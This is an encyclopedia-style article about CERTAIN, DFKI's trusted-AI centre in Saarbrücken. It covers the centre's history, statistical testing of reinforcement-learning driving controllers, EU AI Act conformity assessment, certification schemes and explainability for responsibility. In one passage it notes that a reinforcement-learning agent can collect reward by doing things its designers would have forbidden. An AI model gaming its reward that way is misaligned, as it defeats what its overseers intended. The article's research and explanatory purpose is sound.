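# CERTAIN at DFKI: research on trusted AI and its certification

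## What CERTAIN is and how it came about

The Center for European Research in Trusted AI (CERTAIN) is a research consortium in Saarbrücken, Germany. Its members work on guarantees for artificial intelligence (AI) and on a basis for certifying AI systems. A guarantee here is a supported statement that a system will behave within stated limits under stated conditions. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) launched CERTAIN in September 2023. CERTAIN describes itself as a collaborative initiative that is "legally part of DFKI" and can run projects with outside bodies. Other organisations can join the consortium.

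The centre is not connected with two EU projects of the same name. One concerns automated driving. In the other, the company IDEMIA leads a group of partners building tools for AI compliance and certification between 2025 and 2027, according to Idiap's *CERTAIN*.

DFKI has been a non-profit public-private partnership since 1988. The federal government, several German states, universities and companies have seats on its supervisory board. According to DFKI's *Company Profile*, about 960 researchers and administrators and 600 graduate students work on more than 560 projects at sites across Germany. DFKI receives no institutional base funding. In its entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026), it states that its existence and growth depend on winning projects. Its largest public grants in 2024 came from the federal research ministry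 (about €26.8 million), the federal economics ministry (€13.6 million) and the European Commission (€9.8 million). A centre inside DFKI therefore depends on projects, and CERTAIN grew out of one.

### From a talk in 2021 to the launch

The reasoning behind CERTAIN predates the centre. On 28 September 2021, Philipp Slusallek, a computer scientist who directs DFKI's Saarbrücken site, gave a talk to the German members of CLAIRE, a European network of AI laboratories that he had co-founded. In *Trusted AI in Deutschland*, Slusallek (2021) argued that the usual quality assurance methods fail for systems that learn.

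Engineers have two such ways. They can test instances and generalise from the results, or they can deduce from a theory how a thing must behave. Builders before Newton relied mostly on trial and experience; mechanics later let them calculate whether a structure would stand. Both ways work for ordinary software, because a programmer can run the code on test cases and prove that it turns certain inputs into the right outputs. Slusallek held that both fail for a learning system that interacts with many others. Nobody wrote down the learned behaviour, so it can't be checked against a programmer's intention, and people lack an explanation from which to deduce what the system will do next. Testing is also less reliable, because the system will meet contexts that no tester foresaw.

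Slusallek took his evidence from self-driving cars. In May 2018 Waymo had spoken of up to 62,000 autonomous taxis by the end of that year, Uber had an accident in 2018 and later gave up development, and in 2021 Slusallek still saw no commercial autonomous driving. The example is now out of date, since Waymo sells driverless rides in several American cities. His argument about testing and theory still holds, but the taxis suggest that a company can deploy a learning system without guarantees as strong as those he had in mind.

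Slusallek proposed "guarantees by design". Developers would first define the system's boundaries and its operational design domain, the range of conditions (roads, weather, speeds) in which it is supposed to work. They would then verify the AI components against their specifications, validate them against their intended use, make the system comprehensible to people, and make its interaction with people and other systems safe. All of this would feed into a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a given use. He also argued that Germany and Europe were best placed to supply trusted AI and could use it to set themselves apart commercially. This was still a proposal, and the closing slide lists "Trusted AI" with a question mark, alongside large European language models and a common AI platform, as one possible topic for the German community.

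The project ToCERTAIN, short for "Towards a Centre for European Research in Trusted Artificial Intelligence", funded the proposal. Its money comes from the Saarland economics ministry and the European Regional Development Fund, through which the EU supports regional economies. DFKI's project page, *ToCertain*, gives a grant number but no amount, start date or end date. The lobby register gives only a rough idea of the scale, since it shows that Saarland granted DFKI between €1.16 million and €1.17 million in 2024 for AI research in Saarbrücken but doesn't break this down by project. DFKI lists a July 2026 conference paper under ToCERTAIN, so results were still appearing almost three years after the centre opened.

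The centre opened on 19 September 2023 in the auditorium of Saarland University, as part of the first Trusted AI Day. DFKI's *CERTAIN* (2023) announced technologies that would guarantee that AI systems "perform exactly as they were designed to do", and expressed a particular interest in certificates and seals of quality. It also announced cooperation with France and support for start-ups through Triathlon, the university's centre for entrepreneurship. Slusallek put function before ethics: "Only on the basis of guarantees can we meaningfully discuss its ethics." The centre's later work does not strictly follow that order. Part of it concerns what an AI system ought to do, and a guarantee that a system behaves as designed does not establish that the design was good.

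### Who runs the centre

Slusallek was the founding director. Kevin Baum became head on 1 December 2023, with Christian Müller, an engineer who works on autonomous driving, as co-head.

Baum is a computer scientist and philosopher. According to DFKI's *Kevin Baum is the new head of the CERTAIN Centre*, he had been deputy head of DFKI's new department for neuro-mechanistic modelling since the beginning of 2023, and he kept that post when he became head of CERTAIN. His earlier research was on transparency, traceability and explainability, partly in the interdisciplinary project Explainable Intelligent Systems. At Saarland University he helped design the lecture "Ethics for Nerds", which won a teaching award in 2019 from the Stifterverband, a German association that promotes science. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dr Kevin Baum*, by 2026 he was leading DFKI's group on Responsible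 AI and Machine Ethics, the source of the centre's work on agents that act on moral reasons. Since June 2026 he has also been a research associate in Oxford, where he works with Johann Laux on putting the EU's rules on human oversight into practice.

CERTAIN's older website listed a head and a co-head. The centre now lists an advisory board of Slusallek, Kristian Kersting and Verena Wolf, and an executive board of Baum, Müller, Joshua Berger, Sabine Feld and Simon Ostermann, but no head. Older pages still call Baum the head, but the centre's news of May 2026 and the Oxford profile both call him a member of the executive board. Sources differ on Slusallek's role. CERTAIN's *Trusted AI at AI Action Summit in Paris* lists him among the advisory board members at the summit of February 2025, while a DFKI press release of February 2026, *2nd Trusted AI Day sends a strong signal for trustworthy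 artificial intelligence*, calls him the centre's scientific director.

### Goals and research topics

CERTAIN has four goals. The first is to do excellent research on the trustworthiness of AI. The second is to work with industry, standards bodies, politicians and social groups on certification requirements, "AI trust labels" and public understanding of AI. The third is to "defragment" European work on trustworthy AI, since many neighbouring fields study the subject with differing and often unclear objectives. The fourth is to open channels between its partners and the public through conferences, workshops and joint projects.

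Descriptions of the second of these have varied. In a press release of June 2025, CERTAIN (2025) said that it "does not create labels, but real orientation", and announced a training programme on the EU's AI law. A German government list of state AI measures, Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Ländermaßnahmen* (2026), gives the centre's purpose as the certification of AI systems. In both descriptions, CERTAIN should help determine what requirements an AI system must meet before anyone certifies it, but neither makes clear whether the centre would ever certify systems itself.

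CERTAIN plans to grow in phases. In Phase 1 it aims to establish itself locally and regionally, and in Phase 2 to become a widely visible European "lighthouse centre". After that it plans to add partners and thematic pillars and to form a federation with other lighthouse centres. Progress is hard to judge from outside because CERTAIN gives no dates or measures for the phases and describes them in nearly the same words on its older and current websites.

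Its research topics are easier to pin down. CERTAIN names safe and trustworthy reinforcement learning, the interpretability of large language models, guardrails for large AI models, AI ethics, human oversight and alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want of them. Four methods recur:

- Mechanistic interpretability looks inside a neural network for the internal processes that produce its output.
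- Causal modelling represents how a change in one part of a system affects the others, so that researchers can predict the effect of an intervention. A statistical correlation does not allow that.
- Neuro-explicit modelling combines neural networks with explicit knowledge, such as rules or the laws of mechanics.
- Legal, ethical and empirical studies examine what the technical work should aim at and how people use its results.

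The projects combine these methods. MAC-MERLin adds expert knowledge to reinforcement learning through causal models and several levels of abstraction. MOMENTUM aims to make autonomous systems robust and explainable. Albatross researchers look for ways to let a model keep learning without losing what it already knows, and to make it forget harmful capabilities. Perspicuity and Societal Risk involves lawyers and ethicists in designing systems that people can oversee.

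Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its choices to collect more reward over time. Because the reward is only a summary of what the designers want, an agent can score well by doing something they would have forbidden had they thought of it.

Much of the work on oversight and certification refers to the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Act bans some uses of AI and sets its strictest requirements for others, which it classes as high-risk. These include AI in the safety components of certain regulated products and AI for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Providers of high-risk systems must, among other duties, manage risks, document the system and design it so that people can supervise it.

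### Trust and trustworthiness

The word "trusted" in the centre's name can refer to trust or to trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude, such as a patient's trust in a doctor. Trustworthiness consists of the qualities in the doctor that would justify that trust. Either can occur without the other, since people sometimes trust frauds and distrust competent strangers. Trustworthy AI is therefore AI with properties that would justify relying on it, whether or not people do. CERTAIN mostly uses the term "trusted AI", although most of its technical research concerns these properties.

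The difference matters to the case for funding the centre, because DFKI justifies ToCERTAIN partly by the expectation that guarantees will create the trust users need. Whether they do depends on psychology as well as engineering. Users may ignore a guarantee they cannot follow, and they may be content with a system that has none.

Some critics reject talk of trusting a machine altogether. They call it a category mistake, which means describing one kind of thing in terms that fit only another. They distinguish trust from reliance. A climber relies on a rope and is unlucky if it snaps. If the partner holding the rope walks off, the climber can blame the partner, who had made a commitment and could have kept it. An AI system makes no commitments, so the critics say people should ask how reliable and dependable it is, not whether to trust it.

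CERTAIN published a reply from Baum on its older website. Baum writes that we also trust institutions, organisations and even processes, and that these are "inherently beyond formal provability and verifiability". He thinks AI is in a similar position.

This answers anyone who would confine trust to individual persons, but it is a weaker reply to the argument from the rope. Institutions consist of people who hold offices, make commitments and answer for them, so someone who trusts a court may really be trusting its judges and the rules that bind them. An AI system contains no people, though a defender of Baum could say that trusting the system means trusting the whole arrangement of developers, testers, operators and supervisors around it. Critics can also respond to the appeal to the limits of proof, because reliability has never required proof. Doctors, for example, judge a drug from clinical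 trials. The dispute matters little for research on guarantees, since both sides need to know which properties would justify relying on a system. It matters more when people ask who is responsible for what the system does, because only someone who can commit to a task can break that commitment.

### European partners

France was the first foreign partner DFKI singled out at the launch. IRT SystemX, the French research institute that coordinated the national programme Confiance.ai on trustworthy AI, welcomed the new centre and spoke of joint solutions ready for practical use. In *VivaTech 2024* (2024), an announcement for the Paris technology fair of that name, DFKI said it would sign an agreement with SystemX to bring their initiatives closer together and pool their expertise on the AI Act.

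The tie with Inria, the French national institute for computer science, is older and has produced more. The two institutes have run joint research projects since 2020. At the same fair they planned to extend their cooperation for three years, with a commitment to CLAIRE, in which both are heavily involved. They also run a summer school together. At the October 2025 school near Paris, according to CERTAIN's *IDESSAI*, Baum sat on the scientific committee of the track on responsible AI and machine ethics, and Ostermann and Tanja Bäumel of CERTAIN were to give a practical introduction to mechanistic interpretability. The organisers devoted the 2026 school to trusted AI. The centre also does joint research with Slovakia's Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies, which leads DisAI, a project against disinformation.

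On 5 February 2026 many of these partners met in Saarbrücken for the second Trusted AI Day. Antoine Gautier of QuantPi, a Saarland start-up that tests AI systems, spoke about testing in practice. Matthias Heck of the German Federal Office for Information Security spoke about government guidelines, and Raouf Kerkouche of Inria about privacy in large language models. CERTAIN's programme, *2nd Trusted AI Day*, lists panellists including two researchers from TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research, and people from the car supplier ZF and the testing company TÜV AI.Lab. One of the TNO researchers, Freek Bomhof, had worked in TAILOR, an EU-funded research network on trustworthy AI. Two panellists came from the European Trustworthy AI Association, a non-profit that offers engineers open-source methods and tools. Its scientific coordinator, Bertrand Braunschweig, had earlier coordinated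 the scientific side of Confiance.ai. CERTAIN is thus connected to TAILOR and the association mainly through individuals, whereas DFKI and Inria have a standing agreement.

That agreement has since led to plans for a French-German Center on Artificial Intelligence. On 18 June 2026, the two institutes agreed to found it, according to DFKI's *Milestone for Europe's Digital Sovereignty* (2026). The centre will have offices in both countries, and its first programmes are due in late 2026. Trustworthy AI is among its aims, and it will advise on regulation, ethics and standards. DFKI's announcement does not mention CERTAIN, so it is still unclear how the two centres will divide that work.

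## Guarantees, testing and certification of AI systems

Research on trusted AI depends on four terms that people tend to mix up in everyday speech. Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle on a university campus, and a neural network trained by reinforcement learning steers it.

| Term | Meaning | For the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking that a system meets its specification | Engineers check that the shuttle leaves its lane on fewer than 1 trip in 100, as the specification demands |
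| Validation | Checking that a system does what its intended use requires | Engineers find out whether passengers arrive safely and on time |
| Guarantee | A supported statement that a system will behave within stated limits under stated conditions | "On dry campus roads, below 20 km/h, the shuttle leaves its lane on fewer than 1 trip in 100", together with the evidence |
| Certification | A formal statement by an authorised or independent body that a system meets set requirements | An inspection company examines the evidence and issues a certificate |

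A shuttle that never moves passes verification against a specification that it must stay in its lane, but it fails validation because it doesn't transport anyone. A manufacturer can also publish a well-supported guarantee without a certificate, and some certificates guarantee nothing about how a system behaves. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) point out in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* that meeting this standard does not show that a company's systems comply with the AI Act.

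### Why learned systems are hard to check

Slusallek argued in 2021 that nobody writes down what a learning system learns. This makes such a system hard to check or repair. In ordinary software, a programmer can find the rule that triggers a brake, test it just above and just below its threshold, and correct it without changing the rest. A neural network has no such rule; its behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numerical weights, and further training changes many of them at once.

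Timo Gros, a member of CERTAIN's team and deputy head of DFKI's department for neuro-mechanistic modelling, and his co-workers saw the effect on a simulated racetrack. After they trained a driving network for 20,000 more episodes, its average result improved, but from one area near the start it now reached the goal less than a quarter of the time. The training statistics did not show this.

Driving is also difficult to verify because many techniques for neural networks examine a single decision, checking whether the output stays within bounds for given inputs. A controller makes hundreds of decisions in a row, and each one changes the situation it faces next. Checking every possible sequence of decisions soon becomes impractical. Even the racetrack, a game on squared paper, grew to almost 150 million possible states when Gros's group drew the map more finely.

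Proof is still possible in some cases. DFKI's *Trustworthy AI* describes VeryHuman, a project on humanoid robots, in which researchers build a mathematical model of walking and use control theory to prove that the robot's movements stay safe and stable. Such a proof covers every situation in the model, which testing cannot do, but it applies to the real robot only as far as the model matches the robot.

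### Statistical testing of a trained controller

When proof is not feasible, testers can still estimate how often a controller fails and how far off that estimate might be. In 2020, Gros and his co-workers introduced deep statistical model checking, a method for doing this.

The tester first describes the task as a Markov decision process, which lists the states the vehicle can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probability of every next state after each action. The trained network then chooses all the actions, so only chance still affects how a trip turns out. The tester simulates many trips and uses the share that fail to estimate the true failure rate. The tester can do this without understanding how the network works, because the simulation only needs the network's chosen action in each state.

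On the racetrack, a vehicle has nine ways to change its velocity, and each attempt has a 20% chance of failing, as if the road were slippery. The group estimated the crash risk separately for every starting square. It was mostly below 10% on the smallest track but exceeded 50% over wide areas of two larger tracks. The researchers then made the road more slippery than it had been in training, so that half of all attempts failed, and computed how well the best possible driver would do. Their network matched that driver only near the finish, so the slippery road caused only some of the failures and the rest were due to the network's training.

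How many trips does such a test need? Let p be the unknown failure rate and p̂ the share of failures in n independent runs. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the estimate misses by ε or more, whatever p may be:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

The tester wants this probability to be no larger than some small δ. Setting the right-hand side to at most δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

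To estimate the failure rate to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, the tester sets ε to 0.01 and δ to 0.05. The numerator is then ln 40, or about 3.6889, and the denominator is 0.0002. Dividing them gives 18,444.4, so the tester needs 18,445 runs. If 300 of them fail, the estimated failure rate is 1.63%, and the tester can state that the true rate lies between 0.63% and 2.63%. This procedure gives a wrong interval at most 5% of the time.

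A margin of 0.01 is still too coarse for the shuttle. Its specification allows failure on fewer than 1 trip in 100, and with this margin even a test without failures cannot rule out a rate of exactly 1%. A margin of 0.001 would settle more cases but takes 1,844,440 runs, because a margin ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many runs. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, and other methods for yes-or-no outcomes need fewer runs. If a tester plans 299 runs and sees no failures, the rate can be put below 1% with 95% confidence. For a limit of one in a million, the same reasoning requires almost three million runs without a failure.

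The original method requires a formal, executable model of the task, a practical drawback that *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) identifies. Most researchers who train such controllers have only a simulator. *PyDSMC* (2025), by Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, presents a tool that removes this requirement. The tool, which ToCERTAIN helped to fund, works with any simulator that follows Gymnasium, the usual programming interface in reinforcement learning.

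Gros and colleagues also question how developers often judge a controller, which is by its training curve, a plot of the reward it earned while it was still learning and trying things out. When they ran separate tests during training, the results mostly fell outside the range that the curve suggested. In two single-run examples, the version that looked best on the curve performed substantially worse than the best one available. They searched for exceptions and found rare cases in which the curve was a good enough guide.

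One of their test environments, PGTG, generates random road layouts and can add ice, sand and traffic. A trained driver reached the goal on 84% of trips and hit a wall on 8%. The tool needed 1,000 runs to estimate the probability of hitting a wall to within 0.025, while Hoeffding's inequality would have required 2,952. It needed fewer runs because it used a standard statistical approximation, which achieves the stated confidence level only on average over possible failure rates, whereas sound methods achieve it in every case they cover. Gros and colleagues recommend sound methods for safety-critical uses but leave the approximations as the tool's default, so a certifier would have to change the setting. The group published a paper on PGTG in 2026, according to DFKI's *Neuro-mechanistic Modeling Publications*.

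In another of their experiments, an agent had to cross a grid without touching moving obstacles. Its estimated collision rate was zero, so it would have passed a test for collisions alone. But it reached the goal on only 49% of attempts because, like the shuttle that never moves, it often stood still until time ran out.

### What the runs leave out

All 18,445 runs come from the same simulator. If it contains no cyclists, the failure rate does not cover encounters with them, and further runs only make that figure more precise. The early racetrack had a single vehicle, constant weather and no cameras. The network received the vehicle's exact position and speed, so the tests covered its decisions but not its perception. PGTG adds traffic and limits what the driver can observe, but it still simulates driving on a grid.

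The statistics also apply only to the controller that was tested, so the old figure no longer holds after an update. Averages can mislead too, since a shuttle that fails on 1% of all trips may fail on a third of those that pass one awkward junction. Gros's group dealt with this by mapping the risk square by square. Pedestrians are harder to represent than junctions because they may learn that the shuttle always yields and start stepping in front of it, which no fixed model of random traffic would show.

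A statistical guarantee is therefore only as strong as the argument that the simulator resembles the place of use. That argument has to come from validation, because Hoeffding's inequality does not show whether the simulator is realistic. Testers can compare the simulator with the real shuttle, but 18,445 real trips would be expensive, and they would want to avoid the rare dangerous ones.

### Neuro-explicit and causal models

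Two of CERTAIN's methods address this weakness by giving a system knowledge that it does not have to learn from examples. In a neuro-explicit model, developers write part of that knowledge down. For instance, a shuttle's braking distance follows from its speed and the grip of the road. At 20 km/h it is about 2 metres on dry asphalt and about 16 on ice, and a network with the formula built in does not have to learn the difference from thousands of skids. According to CERTAIN's *Method*, explicit knowledge can also guide learning so that the system generalises better, becomes more robust and is easier to interpret. Engineers can check the written part by ordinary means, but the learned part remains as opaque as before. Developers have to measure how much the combination helps in each system.

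Causal models help predict what happens when conditions change. Suppose that dark patches of road in the training data were usually wet, and vehicles braked badly on them. A network may learn to associate dark asphalt with poor grip and slow the vehicle to a crawl on a freshly laid, dry road. A causal model represents water as the cause of both the dark colour and the poor grip, so it predicts that the new asphalt is safe.

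The prediction is right only if the model represents the causes correctly. CERTAIN says that causal models rest on expert knowledge, assumptions and inferences from data, and that researchers can ideally test them. Jonas Wahl, who works on causality at CERTAIN, co-wrote a 2026 paper on how one family of methods for finding causal structure in data goes wrong. A causal model can extend a guarantee to untested conditions, but the guarantee then also depends on the model's assumptions.

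### Do guarantees come before ethics?

In CERTAIN's launch announcement, Slusallek said that people can meaningfully discuss the ethics of AI only on the basis of guarantees. This is sensible, because if nobody knows what a system will do, people have nothing definite to debate when they ask whether its conduct is acceptable. For example, a firm that promises fair hiring software but can't say how the software treats different groups has only stated that it intends to be fair.

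A guarantee needs a specification, and for hiring software somebody has to decide what fairness means in that specification. For example, an employer might have 100 applicants from each of two groups, with 60 qualified people in one group and 30 in the other, and want to invite only qualified people. If the software invites two thirds of the qualified applicants in each group, it invites 40 people from the first and 20 from the second. If it invites 30 from each, a qualified person has a 50% chance of an invitation in the first group and is certain of one in the second. The employer therefore can't give all qualified applicants the same chance and also invite equal numbers from each group. Engineers can verify that the software follows either rule, but verification doesn't establish which rule to choose or whether the records that define "qualified" were fair.

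Slusallek could reply that this concerns the specification, and that the conduct of the finished system is a separate matter. He would be right about that, since only evidence about behaviour can show that the software follows the chosen rule. But his remark went further. People can reach ethical conclusions about a system that has no guarantee, including the conclusion that a firm should not use it on job applicants until it has one. The launch announcement described systems that perform as designed "considering ethical and functional standards", so somebody must have settled the ethical standards beforehand. Ethical judgement is therefore needed both to choose what to guarantee and to decide whether the guarantee is enough.

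### Conformity assessment under the AI Act

EU law settles some of these choices for high-risk systems. Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act require risk management, data governance, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before a provider puts a high-risk system on the market, it must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets these requirements. The assessment procedure depends on the kind of system.

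For most of the high-risk uses that the EU AI Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, Article 43 lets providers assess their own systems without an outside body examining them first. Providers check their quality management and technical documentation against the requirements, sign an EU declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark.

The rules are stricter for biometric systems, including those for emotion recognition. Their providers may rely on their own assessment only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or, where the Commission has issued them, common specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out such assessments. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the procedure set by the product's own safety law, which often also involves a notified body. Road vehicles fall largely outside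 the scheme because EU type-approval law governs them. The driving controller, a common example in research on guarantees, would therefore mainly be a matter for vehicle authorities.

Harmonised standards matter because the Act's requirements are broad. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure. The Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to work out technical specifications, and their joint committee, JTC 21, is writing them. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary.

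The standards are late. Autischer and colleagues reported in January 2026 that the work would continue into that year, and in September certifiers still described it as unfinished. The delay affected the law's timetable. Under the 2024 text, most high-risk requirements would have applied from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The EU changed the timetable during 2026, so the 2024 dates no longer hold.

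Autischer and colleagues tested what a provider can do in the meantime. They took the emotion recognition software from an art installation, in which a film changes with the viewer's facial expression, and rebuilt it so that they could alter it. Then they worked through an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue is a detailed questionnaire on six dimensions of trustworthiness. They found that the data contained too little information on age and ethnicity to test fairness. The team added this information, retrained the model and improved its accuracy and its results across groups.

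The improved system met the criteria for reliability and fairness. The team lacked the time to cover the remaining dimensions, some of which carried the same level of risk. They found the catalogue useful as a guide for developers but concluded that it can't replace harmonised standards. As long as there are no such standards or common specifications to apply, Article 43 would require a commercial provider of emotion recognition to go to a notified body instead of certifying itself.

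### What CERTAIN has delivered

CERTAIN's researchers have developed methods for guarantees, but the centre has far fewer visible results on certification. Although it names standardisation proposals as one of its aims, its website shows no test scheme, certificate of its own or specific standard that it has helped to write.

This may partly reflect a division of labour. In DFKI's overview, Slusallek says the Innovation and Quality Centre in Kaiserslautern gives companies practical testing and advice, while CERTAIN connects researchers, does basic research on methods and develops ethical guidelines. But in the same statement he says CERTAIN focuses on developing certification.

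The closest CERTAIN has come to showing testing tools in public is a set of demonstrations for the 2025 Hannover Messe, an industrial fair. It announced a training data checker, tests for the output of generative AI, visualisations of how a model decides, and an interface that lets users change parameters and see new predictions. These correspond to its four routes to a guarantee, which it calls design, tools, insight and interaction. A demonstration can show that a method works, but a certifier also needs to know which result counts as a pass.

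The 2025 training programme is similarly hard to trace. CERTAIN's *A Center for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* described modules on risk management, transparency, fairness and technical robustness for people who develop, operate or evaluate AI. The modules were meant to prepare participants for later specialised training and certification. The programme was still under development then, and CERTAIN's current overview of its activities does not list it.

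Winter (2026) reports in *German AI Centers Jointly Train Researchers in Responsible AI* that six German AI centres, including DFKI, ran a separate course and awarded certificates to more than 40 doctoral candidates and researchers in November 2026. The course covered the AI Act, but its certificates attest to what participants learned and play no part in the approval of AI systems.

CERTAIN is also affiliated with Z-Inspection, a process for evaluating the trustworthiness of an AI system at different stages of its life cycle. Assessors develop socio-technical scenarios, which describe the system together with the people and institutions around it, and use them to identify ethical issues and tensions. For a hospital's diagnostic software, a scenario might follow a hurried doctor who disagrees with the software's diagnosis and has to decide whether to accept it. Statistical testing would miss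 this problem because the software may be working exactly as specified. The process is limited as a basis for certification because two teams may imagine different scenarios, and a list of tensions does not by itself yield a pass or a failure. CERTAIN mentions the affiliation on its website but does not name any system it has assessed this way.

Baum, a member of CERTAIN, co-authored a 2026 article in *Computer Law & Security Review* on the AI Act's definition of an AI system. That definition determines which software has to meet the Act's requirements.

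### Other routes to a certificate

Other organisations have moved closer to routine certification. MISSION KI, an initiative launched by Germany's federal ministry for digital affairs and transport, is the most closely related to CERTAIN because DFKI takes part in both. MISSION KI's researchers turn broad qualities such as transparency and non-discrimination into measurable values and test criteria for both low-risk and high-risk systems. DFKI contributes a platform that recommends techniques to developers and another that offers technical tests. It planned to test the methods on five medical applications.

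Germany's TÜV organisations, which inspect cars, lifts and industrial plants, have gone further towards a commercial service. In September 2026, TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI* announced a joint certificate that companies could obtain from the end of the year. It was launched in Berlin on 26 November, with regular operation due in 2027, according to the association's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. The pilot partners were a software company, the police of Baden-Württemberg and a provider in the care sector. The certificate is meant to show which quality and safety requirements a system meets in actual use. In the association's own survey, 73% of respondents considered voluntary certificates and quality seals from independent bodies important. However, its members sell such certificates, and the figure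 does not show that people would understand what one covers.

Austria already has a comparable service, TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture of TÜV AUSTRIA, the Software Competence Center Hagenberg and Johannes Kepler University Linz. Its test scheme, TRUSTED AI, assesses an AI system for a defined application, covering performance, robustness, reliability, secure software development, data protection and responsible use. Companies can begin with a first review, go on to a gap analysis and a technical inspection, and finish with a certificate from TÜV AUSTRIA. APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), the venture's press release, says that the method has proved itself in numerous projects but does not give the number of projects or a failure rate. It also stresses independence, but TÜV AUSTRIA is both the certifier and a partner in the company that helps clients prepare, so a customer would want to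 know how the two organisations keep those roles apart.

A voluntary certificate from any of these schemes does not create a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. Its main use is commercial. For example, the law allows a provider of hiring software to assess its own product, and a certificate lets the provider show an employer that someone else has examined it too.

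## Explanation, responsibility and human oversight

A personnel manager using certified hiring software still has to decide whether to follow its advice about a particular applicant, and for that she needs to know what the advice is based on. Researchers in Saarbrücken began working on this problem in the project Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS), four years before CERTAIN opened.

### What explanations are for

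The philosopher Lena Kästner led EIS, first from Saarland University and later from Bayreuth. According to Explainable Intelligent Systems' *our team*, the other principal investigators were the philosophers Ulla Wessels and Eva Schmidt, the computer scientist Holger Hermanns, the lawyer Georg Borges and the psychologist Markus Langer. Baum was an associated researcher. According to the Volkswagen Foundation's project record, *Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS)*, the main grant of €1,859,990 ran from May 2021 to May 2024. The foundation had already given €149,900 for a planning phase in 2019.

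The idea for the project came out of the lecture "Ethics for Nerds". Baum recalled in Saarland University's *How does artificial intelligence make decisions?* that explanations seemed to matter for many of the things society wants from AI. He asked how much they actually mattered, why, and whether existing methods could deliver what people hoped for.

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, proposed a model in which an explanation works only through a person's understanding. A technical method first supplies information, such as a list of the facts that most influenced a recommendation. This information helps a person understand the system, and that understanding then affects whether the person gets what they wanted. Context influences the last two steps, so a chart that helps an experienced recruiter with an hour to spare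 may be useless to a beginner with two minutes.

People's interests in an AI system depend on their role. The developer of hiring software wants to find its errors, and the employer wants it to comply with the law. The recruiter needs to know when to rely on it, and the applicant wants fair treatment. A regulator wants to be able to establish who is to blame if something goes wrong. Langer and his co-authors found more than 100 publications that linked explanations to such interests, but most asserted the link without testing it.

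In their model, Langer and colleagues also distinguish between knowing whether a system has a desired property, which they call epistemic satisfaction, and the system actually having it, which they call substantial satisfaction. If an explanation reveals that the software marks down applicants from certain postcodes, the applicant knows that it treats her unfairly, but the software is no fairer until somebody changes it. Explanations can always contribute to epistemic satisfaction, but substantial satisfaction may require a redesign.

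Researchers can find out where an explanation fails by asking recruiters to predict the software's score for a new applicant. If the recruiters can't, they have not understood the software from the explanation. If they can but still make poor decisions, they may need something other than an explanation.

### From responsibility to reasons

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, closely examined one of these interests, that of having somebody to hold responsible. In their example, a personnel manager called Herbert uses software that ranks applicants, including April, a Black woman. Their argument has five steps.

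1. When a decision made with AI seriously wrongs someone, there should be a person whom others can justly blame for it.
2. Often only a person who makes the final decision can fill that role.
3. People are directly responsible for an act only if they are in a position to know what they are doing, under the description that matters morally.
4. Without an explanation of the software's recommendation, the person who decides is often not in that position.
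5. The most suitable explanation gives the software's reasons, meaning the information it relied on, what that information counted for or against, and how strongly.

One reason for the first step is that a person who expects blame has an incentive to take care. Another is that April has a claim to an apology or amends from someone, because people built, bought and ran the software that rejected her, whereas she would have nobody to blame if a storm had cost her the job.

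The second step has to rule out the developers and the company that bought the system. So many people contribute to such software that it may be impossible to say whose fault a bad recommendation was. Each of them may also have been unable to foresee it, through no fault of their own. They may even have built the least biased system possible, one that still fails in rare cases. Baum and colleagues accept some exceptions, since a driverless car may have no time to hand over to a person, and a bad film recommendation does too little harm to justify the effort.

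In an example of the third step, someone turns on a light and, through an unforeseeable fault, electrocutes a neighbour. She is responsible for flipping the switch but not for the electrocution.

For the fourth step, suppose that Herbert follows accredited software that he has good reason to trust, and that it has marked April down for her race and gender. He knows that he is rejecting her, but he cannot know that he is discriminating against her. Now suppose that he disagrees with the software. He had placed April among the top three for her grades from Yale, her foreign language and her work abroad, and the software leaves her out. The software may be biased, or it may have detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so whatever he does is arbitrary. He could go by the software's track record, but a track record is hard to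 establish in hiring, where nobody sees how the rejected applicants would have done. And if he ignored the software whenever its choice differed from his, there would be no point in having it.

If the software gave reasons, Herbert could settle the disagreement. It may be over a fact, such as how much relevant experience April has, which he can look up. Or it may be over how to weigh the facts. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The software might treat the bribe as cancelling the value of the degree and also count it against April's character, while an unscrupulous Herbert sees a well-connected family as an asset. Some explanation methods would tell him only that the software would have recommended April if there had been no bribe, so he could not tell what role the bribe had played.

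The fourth step is too strong, though. In the case of disagreement, Herbert knows that such software can hide biases. If he follows it anyway, April can blame him for taking that risk with her application, even if he did not knowingly discriminate. An explanation therefore changes what he is responsible for, but he may bear some responsibility without one. The argument better supports the claim that he can't decide well without the software's reasons.

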